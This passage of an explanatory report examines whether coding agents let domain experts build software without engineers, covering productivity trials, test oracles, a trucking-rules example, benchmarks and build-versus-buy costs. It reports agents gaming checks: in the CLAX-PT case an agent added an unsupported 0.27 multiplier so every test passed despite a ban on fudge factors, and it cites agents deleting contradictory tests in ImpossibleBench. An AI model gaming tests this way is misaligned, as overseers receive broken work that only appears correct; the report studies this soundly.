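Neither of the later estimates clearly differs from zero, but METR thinks they understate the benefit. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

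The original trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports also holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The developer found it plausible that AI was a hindrance in early 2025, but much less plausible a few months later, after the models had improved.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial to see how much the benefit varied. The average speedup was 6%, rising to 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. These differences are modest, but the people most enthusiastic about agents had largely stayed out of the trial.

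Other methods give much larger estimates. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings for seven of its technical staff ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey reported in May said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in the first trial.

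It remains unclear whether senior or junior programmers gain more from agents. A systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), found that juniors generally appear to benefit more from AI coding tools. Results for seniors ranged from smaller gains to no effect or a loss of productivity, but one study found benefits only for experienced developers.

### Trials with people from other fields

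In an early trial, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether AI could give people a technical skill they lacked. They gave consultants three data science tasks that were outside their training and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Of the 573 participants, those with access to ChatGPT and some training in using it scored higher than those without, but still did worse than professional data scientists. ChatGPT was a chatbot at the time, so a current agent might close more of the gap.

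Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial with social scientists, who know their research subjects well but mostly aren't professional programmers. The company recruited researchers who hadn't yet adopted a coding agent and gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code, starting in March 2026. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they did not submit or post more papers.

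Researchers who had chosen to use agents before the trial produced more than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work higher. When the trial assigned access at random, it found no such gain in finished papers, which suggests that some of the early adopters' advantage came from the researchers themselves rather than the agents. The same could be true of the lawyers and managers in Anthropic's session records.

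The trial doesn't prove that agents fail to help, though. Social science papers often take longer than six months, so some of the extra projects may still become papers. The difference in AI use between the groups was also fairly small, which would make any effect on output hard to detect. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for analysis and 34% for data cleaning, compared with 35% and 25% in the control group.

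*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) is a much larger trial that includes people who don't code. The team registered the one-day experiment at an Indian IT services firm in August 2026. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees, including 2,556 "non-coders" from functions such as sales and marketing. Developers and technical leaders worked with no AI, with GitHub Copilot running a weaker Claude model, or with Copilot offering a choice of weaker and stronger Claude models. Non-coders always had one of the two Copilot versions, because the team thought it unfair to make them program without help.

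Each participant attempted 14 tasks on an internal application whose code had never been online. Half the tasks came with a formal specification. The other half came with only an interview transcript in which a non-technical colleague described what they wanted, so participants had to work out the requirements themselves. The researchers expect AI to help less with the interview tasks. They also had the AI models attempt every task alone, so they can measure how much a non-coder adds.

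The registration includes no results. When results appear, they will bear more on specification than on domain expertise, because the interviews contain everything needed to pass the tests and participants learn only how many tests their code has passed. A dispatcher's ability to recognise an illegal shift would therefore not help.

### Whether people learn to code with AI help

The evidence so far is discouraging about whether novices can become competent by working with an agent. In a January 2026 experiment for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior engineers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically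 significant.

People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code. But they chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have scored better because they were more eager to learn.

That assistant answered questions in a chat window, and agents may leave people with even less understanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared coding agents with chatbots among 59 computer science students, who had an average of more than five years' coding experience. Agent users were more productive but understood their code less well, and their results were less closely related to their prior skill. Their weaker understanding became a disadvantage when they had to extend what they had built. They had needed about half as many prompts as chatbot users on the first task, but they needed more on the extension, an average of 6.8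 compared with 4.7.

The consultants in Wiles and colleagues' trial showed no sign of lasting learning either. Once they lost access to ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions than colleagues who had never had it. A payroll manager may not mind this while the agent can make the next change, but it becomes a problem when the agent can't find a fault and the manager has to work out what to ask for.

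## Knowing whether the software is right

Before the payroll manager can ask an agent to fix a fault, someone has to notice it, and that means knowing what the program should have produced. Software testers call the source of the right answer an "oracle". In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test-oracle problem as the challenge of telling a system's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. An agent can easily invent a thousand workers and run them all through the payroll program, but this reveals little unless somebody knows what each of them should be paid.

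Sometimes another program can act as the oracle, such as the old payroll system that the new one replaces. Otherwise a person has to judge whether the output is right. Their tests depend on how well they understand the rule, and if they misunderstand it and the program contains the same mistake, the tests pass. *Domain Expertise Has Always Been the Real Moat* describes an engineer new to clinical coding who has "no oracle" in this sense.

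### A worked example from trucking

The dispatcher in the same essay is a good example because the US limits on drivers' hours, set by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), are public. Suppose a dispatcher asks a coding agent for a program that flags any truck driver scheduled to drive more than 11 hours or work more than 14. The agent writes code that adds up each driver's hours and compares the totals with the two limits. An engineer tests it with a 10-hour drive, a 12-hour drive and a 15-hour shift with no time off. The program correctly accepts the first and flags the other two.

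Then a driver who has had the night off starts at 06:00, drives until 11:00, goes off duty for four hours while a warehouse unloads the truck, and drives again from 15:00 to 21:00. The shift includes 11 hours of driving and 11 hours of work, so the program accepts it. But under FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a truck driver may not drive beyond the 14th consecutive hour after coming on duty, and off-duty time does not extend that period, so driving from 20:00 to 21:00 is illegal.

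A dispatcher would probably notice the error, having seen slow warehouses use up drivers' days, but an engineer new to trucking would see nothing wrong with 11 hours. A test using this same shift, with 20:00 entered as the latest time the driver may drive, would catch it.

The obvious correction, counting 14 hours from the start of the shift whatever the driver does in between, can give the wrong answer when the truck has a sleeper berth. Drivers may split their ten hours of rest into one period of at least two hours and another of at least seven in the berth, if the two total at least ten. Neither period then counts towards the 14 hours. If this driver sleeps in the berth from 21:00 to 04:00, the four hours at the warehouse no longer count and the whole shift is legal. To give the right answer, the program needs information about where the driver will spend the night.

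| The same hours, worked by | Program that adds up hours | Program that counts 14 hours from the start | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck driver who then goes home for ten hours | Legal | Illegal after 20:00 | Illegal after 20:00 |
| A truck driver who then spends seven hours in the berth | Legal | Illegal after 20:00 | Legal |
| A bus driver | Legal | Illegal after 20:00 | Illegal after 20:00 |

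The second program gives the right answer for the bus driver only by accident. Bus drivers may drive for at most ten hours, and this driver reaches that limit at 20:00. Their limit on working time is 15 hours, and off-duty time doesn't count towards it. If the driver had stopped driving at 10:00 instead of 11:00, driving until 21:00 would have been legal, but the program would still have rejected it.

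Rules also change. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) changed the trigger for a 30-minute break from eight hours on duty to eight hours of driving. A test that requires a break for a driver who loads for three hours and then drives for six was correct before the change but is now wrong.

This example is invented, and a strong model might well know the 14-hour rule and ask about it. But nobody could count on a model to know and ask about an exception that isn't on a government website.

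### When the agent writes the tests

Agents write tests as well as code, so the dispatcher might leave the testing to the agent. But a model that has read the code may write tests that simply record what the code does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a finding by Konstantinou and colleagues that the expected results models write tend to match what a program does instead of what it should do. In a follow-up, tests that models generated from faulty code caught about 14% of faults, down from 25%. In the trucking example, such a test would list the 15-hour day as legal. It would then fail when somebody corrected the program, which might lead them to undo the correction.

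Writing the tests from the requirements avoids some of this. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five language models written requirements for ten real bugs and asked for the expected results, without showing them the code. The models' answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software's behaviour. Ten bugs is a small sample, and Ma wrote each requirement from the programmers' fix, so it already contained the answer. The dispatcher's request, by contrast, left out the exception, so a model that followed it would have written the wrong test.

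Agents can also try to pass the tests instead of doing the task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a benchmark, SpecBench, in which the gap between agents' results on visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the code. In another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating, and some agents deleted the tests.

### Recognising an error and stating the rule

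A dispatcher can recognise an illegal shift only by looking at it. Once a program checks the schedules, people tend to stop checking them by hand, so a shift that the program wrongly approves may go unnoticed. To prevent the error, the dispatcher would have to remember the sleeper berth when writing the request, without a bad schedule as a reminder.

Engineers can help with both. They are used to asking about the edges of a rule, for instance whether "more than 11 hours" means in one calendar day. It doesn't, because a driver who starts at midnight can drive for 11 hours with a half-hour break, rest from 11:30 to 21:30, and then drive until the next midnight, for a total of 13 and a half hours. The dispatcher may know this but not think to mention it.

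Engineers can also find some errors without knowing the right answers. Metamorphic testing, one of the techniques that Barr and colleagues survey, checks whether a program's answers relate to each other as they should. Starting the same shift three hours later shouldn't change whether it is legal, so an engineer who knows nothing about trucking can catch a program that wrongly restarts its count at midnight. The same check would miss the error about the 14-hour period, because the program gets that shift wrong no matter what time the shift starts.

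An engineer can make recognition easier by running the new program alongside the dispatcher's own schedules for a month and showing the dispatcher only the cases where the two differ. This takes time, which is one reason *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) counts verification separately from writing the code when it compares building software with buying it. The paper leaves open whether better agents will also lower the cost of verification. A team that understands the work and can check the results may spend less on verification than one that can't.

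### The invalid calculation in CLAX-PT

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) documents a program that passed its tests despite a wrong calculation. Nguyen, a physicist, spent 12 working days supervising Claude Code while it built CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of code that predict how galaxies cluster. An established program, CLASS-PT, already made these predictions, so the agent could compare its results with trusted ones, a better check than most business projects have.

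Nguyen logged 15 problems. The agent solved 10 alone, including data in the wrong order and a grid with the wrong spacing. Nguyen helped it solve two more faster by noticing results of the wrong size. The other three needed a physicist's judgment.

The error that took the longest to fix was in the program's design. The program predicts how galaxies appear to cluster when their motion distorts their apparent positions, and its predictions were off by 8% to 86%. The agent spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting coefficients, and each repair made some other result worse. The design treated a smearing effect as equal in all directions, but the effect depends on the angle to the line of sight. When Nguyen asked the agent to reconsider whether the design could represent the physics at all, the agent reaffirmed the design. It changed its approach only when Nguyen named the missing concept.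 It then rebuilt that part of the program in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

Two of the nine outputs still missed the 1% target. The agent added a multiplier to one formula, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine outputs within 1%. Every test passed, and the agent saved the change. But 0.27 had no basis in the theory. It made the results match for one set of assumptions about the universe and would have given wrong predictions for any other. In payroll software, the equivalent would be a fixed adjustment that makes last month's totals correct but every other month's wrong. Nguyen's written instructions had banned fudge factors from the start, but the agent treated this one as an ordinary free parameter.

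Nguyen asked what the number stood for in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that the number had no source. With the multiplier set to zero, errors rose above 1% again, which showed that it had masked a fault. The correct formula, which took three lines of code and no tuned number, replaced the patch 50 minutes after the agent had added it.

The case only partly supports Brethorst. A careful engineer who knew no physics could have asked where 0.27 came from, and the agent answered correctly once someone asked. Nguyen suggests requiring that question whenever an agent adds a parameter. The 33 wasted sessions are better evidence that domain expertise matters, because a general prompt to reconsider failed and a concept from physics worked. Still, this was one project with one supervisor, who reconstructed some interventions from memory. Nguyen also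 stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the log can't show how often following a physicist's hunches would have been worse than leaving the agent alone.

Another part of physics was easier for agents. Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, found them extremely effective at calculations about the strong nuclear force, whose steps can each be checked separately. Once an agent had completed one calculation, the instructions could be reused for similar ones, which took a few hours and little effort from the user. Lundstrum still needed to know the common mistakes to write instructions that prevented them.

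Mistakes get through even in mathematics, where a reader can check every step. OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model on October 6. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had undermined an argument and other work that relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 more the same day.

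### How much professional work models get right

If models come to know each field as well as its experts do, experts will lose their advantage in checking the results. The best-known test of models on professional work is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which (*DAYJOB*, 2026). Companies still report GDPval scores when they release models, but *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) calls the test "woefully inadequate" for current models because OpenAI designed it before agents were widely used.

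GDPval's tasks are also short and come with what is needed to do them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that the median task in the public set takes an expert 2.34 hours and includes one reference file, and *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes the deliverables as self-contained. Such tasks don't test some of what an expert contributes, such as noticing that a file is missing.

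Newer benchmarks are closer to office work. In *DAYJOB*, the agent has to write documents such as insurance appeal letters and credit memos from mixed healthcare and finance records. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests models on 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, along with the complete workbooks or data files for each request. Experts wrote 791 yes-or-no criteria, about 11 per request, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its request. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 20 model configurations, passed 38.3% of the time, and the median was 19.3%.

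Work with a pass rate like that can still be mostly right. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass about 38% of its attempts. But somebody still has to find the 8% of criteria it missed, and in payroll each mistake could affect someone's wages.

Scores on GDPx are lower still. It covers 11 specialised fields, including chip design, software engineering and law, and the best model scores 12%. Almost every model scores exactly zero in finance and law. Kan and colleagues tried to write tasks that defeat leading models, so the scores are evidence that very hard professional tasks remain, but little evidence of how models perform on everyday work. Safety filters also lowered some models' totals.

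OpenAI has figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's own researchers without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, but results differed widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. So even at a leading AI company, this specialised kind of coding still usually needed a person.

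OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation. These researchers are experts in the field the agents work in, so they can choose suitable tasks and recognise a bad result. A firm without such experts might do much worse with the same agents.

The researchers were unsure how long their expertise would matter. In interviews, they criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

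### Whether models will learn the rest

How long expertise protects its holder depends partly on where the knowledge is. The 14-hour rule is written into regulation, so any model can read it. The firm's records show whether a driver has already worked 65 hours this week, and an agent can check them once the firm gives it access. Years of delivery times may show that one warehouse always keeps trucks waiting for three hours, but somebody would have to think of looking. A promise never to schedule a certain driver on Thursday nights might exist only in two people's heads.

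An agent with full access to the firm's systems would lack only knowledge of the promise, and it could learn that from the dispatcher's corrections. Each time the dispatcher rejects a schedule and explains why, the agent can save the explanation. It would learn the exceptions one at a time, without the dispatcher having to list them.

Brethorst writes that no "skill file" (written instructions for an agent) contains the tacit knowledge of somebody who has reconciled a thousand payrolls. But AI companies don't need such a person to write everything down, because they can pay professionals to describe good answers to individual tasks and train models on the results. The criteria in GDP.xlsx are expert judgments of this kind, though its makers use them for testing. Kan and colleagues, who worked with 14 specialised data suppliers, say that startups building training environments have greatly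 improved benchmarks for particular fields over the past year. With enough examples, a model might pick up judgments that no expert has stated as a general rule, much as a trainee does.

Progress may be slower here than in coding. Training works best where something can check the answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as its headline measures suggest. Experts who write criteria can include only the ones that come to mind, so the sleeper berth could be left out again. AI companies also have no interest in one trucking firm's exceptions, which change whenever the firm gains a customer or loses a manager.

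Nguyen thinks scaling up models would not obviously close the gap in CLAX-PT, but leaves open whether more capable agents would check where 0.27 came from without being prompted. That project ran in April 2026, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. It would be risky to plan a career assuming agents will keep making the same mistakes.

Knowing a field's published rules already seems to offer little protection by itself. Knowing how a particular firm works and noticing when an answer doesn't fit should offer protection for longer. These skills may not earn high pay, though, since intermediate users did nearly as well as experts in Anthropic's session records.

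## From written code to software that people use

Even a payroll program that calculates every wage correctly cannot pay anyone until somebody installs it, connects it to the bank and keeps it running. Agents have made the code easy to produce. Whether a payroll manager can do without an engineer depends on whether agents have made these other steps easy too.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* has the most detailed measurements. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records of their work and Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot. They measured output at six stages: lines of code, files, commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (requests for other people to review commits and merge them into a project), projects worked on, and releases (numbered versions packaged for people to install).

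The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive coding agents, and autonomous coding agents. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's own machine, edit files while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

To account for the bursts of work that complicated Quispe and Xu's study, the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool and had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Using data from the previous year also made it less likely that the matched developers were privately using the same kind of AI.

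The table shows how much weekly output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with each developer's earlier average. The first three columns show how much each generation added.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
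| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | 30% |

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, about 140% when developers also used interactive agents, and about 180% with all three tools. Developers worked on only about 50% more projects and published about 30% more releases.

These figures average each developer's percentage change, so someone going from one commit a week to two counts as much as a full-time programmer who doubles a far larger output. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. Total output therefore rose by less than these averages. Agents also tend to write wordier code than people do, which inflates the first row of the table but not the last.

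As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. A GitHub Pro subscription had no lasting effect. Adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, was associated with 23% more commits. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so 23% is a rough upper limit on the gain that could come from adopters being busy. That is far below the 109% gain for interactive agents. It could explain much of autocomplete's 36% gain, although the randomised trials of Copilot found a gain of similar size.

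The release figures are the least certain. They cover only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and Codex were both close to zero.

### Why ten times the code adds so little

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. A release, for example, needs finished features and someone's time to test and package them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. The researchers estimated it from the autocomplete column because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any gain at a later stage must have passed through the stages in between. The best fit was 0.25.

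With that elasticity, if the output of one stage is multiplied by *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

(*θ* ÷ *A*³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

Here *θ* is the weight on what comes from the earlier stage. Suppose agents write a firm's code, one engineer reviews it, and the two have equal weights, so *θ* is 0.5. Ten times as much code gives (0.0005 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.26. The firm gets 26% more finished work:

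| Code from the agents | Equal weights | The study's fitted weight (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | +21% | +43% |
| Ten times as much | +26% | +59% |
| Unlimited | +26% | +59% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling. After that, the engineer has as much code as they can deal with, and any more has to wait. If the elasticity were 1 or higher, the benefit would have no such limit.

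The 59% ceiling applies to a single step, and there are five steps between lines of code and a release. Applying the formula five times with the fitted weight gives a ceiling of about 9% more releases, however much code AI writes. Autocomplete's 10% gain has already reached that ceiling, so if the model is roughly right, a tool that only writes code faster would not increase releases any further.

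The researchers call the model highly stylised. It uses the same two numbers at every step and holds human effort fixed, although developers who save time writing code can spend some of that time reviewing.

### Whether later tools ease the bottleneck

Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the most that a tool that only writes code could, so they probably also help with later steps. For example, they can summarise a change for its reviewer. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by much more than commits because they open the pull requests themselves. People still have to review and merge those requests, decide what belongs in the product and publish it.

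Help at these later steps is worth more because fewer steps remain to reduce its effect. A tool that let a team publish 20% more releases from the same finished code would achieve more than unlimited free code. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says AI can clear up slow processes as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Demirer suggests making teams smaller and moving the people this frees to merging, releasing and maintenance.

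The bottleneck may already be less severe than these figures indicate. Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the developers' records, which end in March 2026, cover only a few months after that.

### More apps without more use

Developers are publishing more software on several platforms, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. They added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. After a long decline, new apps on Google Play reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. Publishing did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

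Total use of the new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* leaves two explanations open: many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may have limited attention for new ones. The researchers rule out a third, that the new apps suit small groups of users better, on the grounds that the share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. That argument seems weaker than the others, because if launches doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would reach ten ratings than before.

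None of this covers software that firms build for themselves, such as the dispatcher's scheduling tool. Firms may use a tool like that without the reviews that slow professional developers down but give somebody else a chance to notice what is wrong with it.

### Complexity, review and security

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined how code changed in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Developers added several times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The code's complexity, a score for how hard it is to follow, rose by 42% and stayed high. Warnings from an automated checker rose by 30%.

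Larger programs produce more warnings, and once the researchers adjusted for size and pace, the adopters no longer had significantly more of them, though their code was still about 9% more complex. Complexity slows later work, but by the study's estimates it would have to triple to cancel out Cursor's benefit, so a 42% rise can't explain why the benefit vanished. The researchers suspect that many developers became frustrated and used the tool less.

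The gains in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study lasted at least 30 weeks, perhaps because the tools were newer. Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025, near the end of the period in which these projects adopted it. But projects that kept adjusting their Cursor settings, a sign of continued use, had larger increases in complexity and warnings, so better tools that people keep using could make the problem worse. For a payroll manager who was never going to read the code, complexity matters only if the code becomes too complex for the agent, or for the engineer the manager calls when the agent fails.

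Reviewers have more to read as well. If a team opened 148% more pull requests, as in the table, but spent no more time on review, each request would get about 40% as much time as before. Malo and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues in which open-source projects using Copilot received more contributions but needed more coordination. He and colleagues cite an analysis in which maintainers accepted 84% of 567 pull requests from Claude Code, which could be because the code was good or because they reviewed it in a hurry.

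There is less evidence on security. The checker's warnings cover other faults as well as security problems, and some are false alarms, so they don't show whether Cursor made these projects less secure. Earlier experiments with pre-agent tools had conflicting results on whether people write less secure code with AI help. A domain expert building alone has no colleague to catch a missing permission check.

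### Putting a large system together

Firms usually need more than a single program. A typical business system has web pages, a database, logins and different permissions for different staff, which all have to work together. In *SaaSBench*, Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build and launch 30 such systems from scratch, without human help. Each agent received a requirements document, averaging about 4,400 lines, and notes that settled ambiguous points.

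Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested with the open-source agent OpenHands, scored 18%. More than 95% of failures came before the agents reached the detailed business rules. The agents couldn't get the parts to start and connect, kept trying fixes without making progress, or stopped early, treating the work as finished.

That result is a problem for Brethorst's argument, because the requirements documents contained nearly everything a domain expert could be expected to state, and the agents still failed at ordinary engineering. It also doesn't show that the agents would have got the business rules right, because a system that won't start can't be tested on them. An engineer might have fixed some of these projects by spending a day on the setup, in which case one engineer could support several domain experts.

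The models date from spring 2026, and scores on an easier test are now much higher. On Vibe Code Bench, agents build simpler web applications from short descriptions, with much of the setup done in advance. Malo and colleagues report that nine recent models scored between 86% and 92% in October. Because these models are newer and the tasks are also easier, the two benchmarks can't show how much of the difference is progress. The Vibe Code Bench scores average tests of what a user can do on the screen and leave out security and long-term operation.

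### When building costs less than buying

A customer who can build a working tool may still be better off buying one. Malo and colleagues compare the two for a particular customer and a particular job over *T* months:

Cost of buying = Σ*p* + *I* + *A* + *S*

Cost of building = *B* + *V* + *M* + Σ(*h* + *m*) + *λF*

The buyer pays *p* each month, plus the cost of connecting the product to other systems (*I*), administering it (*A*) and being locked in to the supplier (*S*). The builder pays to write the software (*B*), verify it (*V*) and move existing records and users to it (*M*), then pays for hosting (*h*) and maintenance (*m*) every month. *λF* is the expected cost of failures. Building makes sense if it costs less after the customer adjusts for hard-to-price factors such as convenience, control and trust.

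The software needs only the functions this customer uses, so a team that records its screens and trims the clips doesn't have to reproduce every feature of the commercial product. The figures below, which are invented, compare that team with the payroll firm over three years.

| Invented costs over three years | Screen recorder, 20 staff | Payroll, 300 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription (Σ*p*) | $8,640 | $86,400 |
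| Integration (*I*) | $300 | $10,000 |
| Administration (*A*) | $600 | $12,000 |
| Lock-in (*S*) | $200 | $5,000 |
| Total cost of buying | $9,740 | $113,400 |
| Writing (*B*) | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Verification (*V*) | $800 | $60,000 |
| Migration (*M*) | $200 | $15,000 |
| Hosting (Σ*h*) | $720 | $10,800 |
| Maintenance (Σ*m*) | $2,160 | $90,000 |
| Expected failures (*λF*) | $100 | $40,000 |
| Total cost of building | $5,480 | $230,800 |

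Building the screen recorder saves $4,260 for a team of 20. The saving depends on team size because the subscription costs $12 per person each month, while the cost of building hardly changes. For a team of ten, buying would cost $5,420, slightly less than building.

In the payroll case, building costs about twice as much as buying. Free code would save only $15,000 of the $117,400 difference, and the combined cost of verification, maintenance and expected failures would still have to fall by more than half before building became cheaper than buying. The failure figure assumes a 10% chance of losing $400,000 in back pay, penalties and repairs. A payroll vendor checks a new tax rule once and spreads the cost over all its customers, while this firm would bear the whole cost. In the most heavily regulated fields, certification would add to the cost of verification.

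Domain expertise mainly reduces the cost of verification (*V*) and the expected cost of failures (*λF*), so a payroll manager still has to pay for hosting and for somebody to fix the connection to the bank. Better agents clearly lower the cost of building the software (*B*), but for payroll the choice depends on whether they also lower the costs of verification, maintenance and failures, a question Malo and colleagues leave open.

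### Whether customers are building

The most direct evidence comes from the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Among respondents whose organisations regularly use AI, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build it in-house with coding agents.

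The answers ranged from 41% in technology to 17% in the public sector. Healthcare providers and health insurers were at 39%, surprisingly high for a regulated industry, and other insurance companies were at 19%. Only 47 people answered for healthcare and 40 for insurance, so either of those figures could easily be off by more than ten points. A hospital that builds its own software for staff rotas would also count, although rotas are far less regulated than patient records.

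Respondents could answer yes on the basis of a single small feature. The survey didn't cover how much money the organisation saved, whether anyone still used the replacement, or who built it. Technology companies, which have plenty of engineers, top the list, so the 32% is weak evidence that people without programming skill are building software instead of buying it.

EY (2026) polled at least 500 senior US executives and also reports that many organisations are developing custom software in-house. Most leaders in the poll were reconsidering their approach to AI because of the cost of running the models. That cost belongs in *B* and sometimes in *h*.

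Other evidence collected by Malo and colleagues points to less substitution. Of the 13,338 people in Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey who said what their in-house software was for, 77% were writing small scripts, 63% were building internal tools for their team, and only 19% were replacing a paid vendor. Many of the scripts probably do jobs that nobody would have bought a product to do.

In the US national accounts, packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so its measured value doesn't change if the same developers build twice as much with agents, and a tool built by a payroll manager may not count.

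Lucid, a software company, has described how its product team looked at commercial tools for researching customer accounts, then built its own, called Archie, around the team's data. Archie had running costs and needed code reviews and security work, and the team was unsure how it would maintain the tool. The team had much more technical help nearby than a trucking firm would have.

No study has yet followed individual customers from building a tool to cancelling a subscription, so the number of purchases that domain experts have replaced with their own tools is unknown.

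### What software vendors stand to lose

Vendors' results don't yet show a broad loss of customers. Columbus' *Software isn't dying, it's being repriced* notes that Salesforce reported $11 billion in revenue the day after McKinsey published its survey. That revenue is compatible with the survey, because a purchase that a customer never makes doesn't show up as a cancellation, and one very large vendor can grow while smaller ones struggle.

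Even customers who build nothing can ask for a lower price if a vendor believes they could replace its product. Vendors may therefore face pressure to cut prices before their sales fall. Narrow tools for recording screens or merging PDF files are the most exposed. Vendors offer more than code if they hold shared data, connect to many other systems or accept legal responsibility for mistakes.

Free alternatives to commercial software are becoming more common. For 12 commercial products, Malo and colleagues found 575 open-source projects that might replace them, a third of them created after February 2025. They treat 575 as an upper limit because they used keyword rules for some of the matching. In a smaller sample, the newer projects had a median of four contributors, compared with 167 for those from before ChatGPT. The older projects have had longer to attract contributors, but a firm that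 depends on a tool with only four takes on some of the risk that a vendor would otherwise carry.

In 12 days of public work, contributors to the Craft suite and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of code for 12 applications meant to compete with products such as Photoshop and Excel. But according to the project's own roadmaps, the typical application was about 50% ready for real work.

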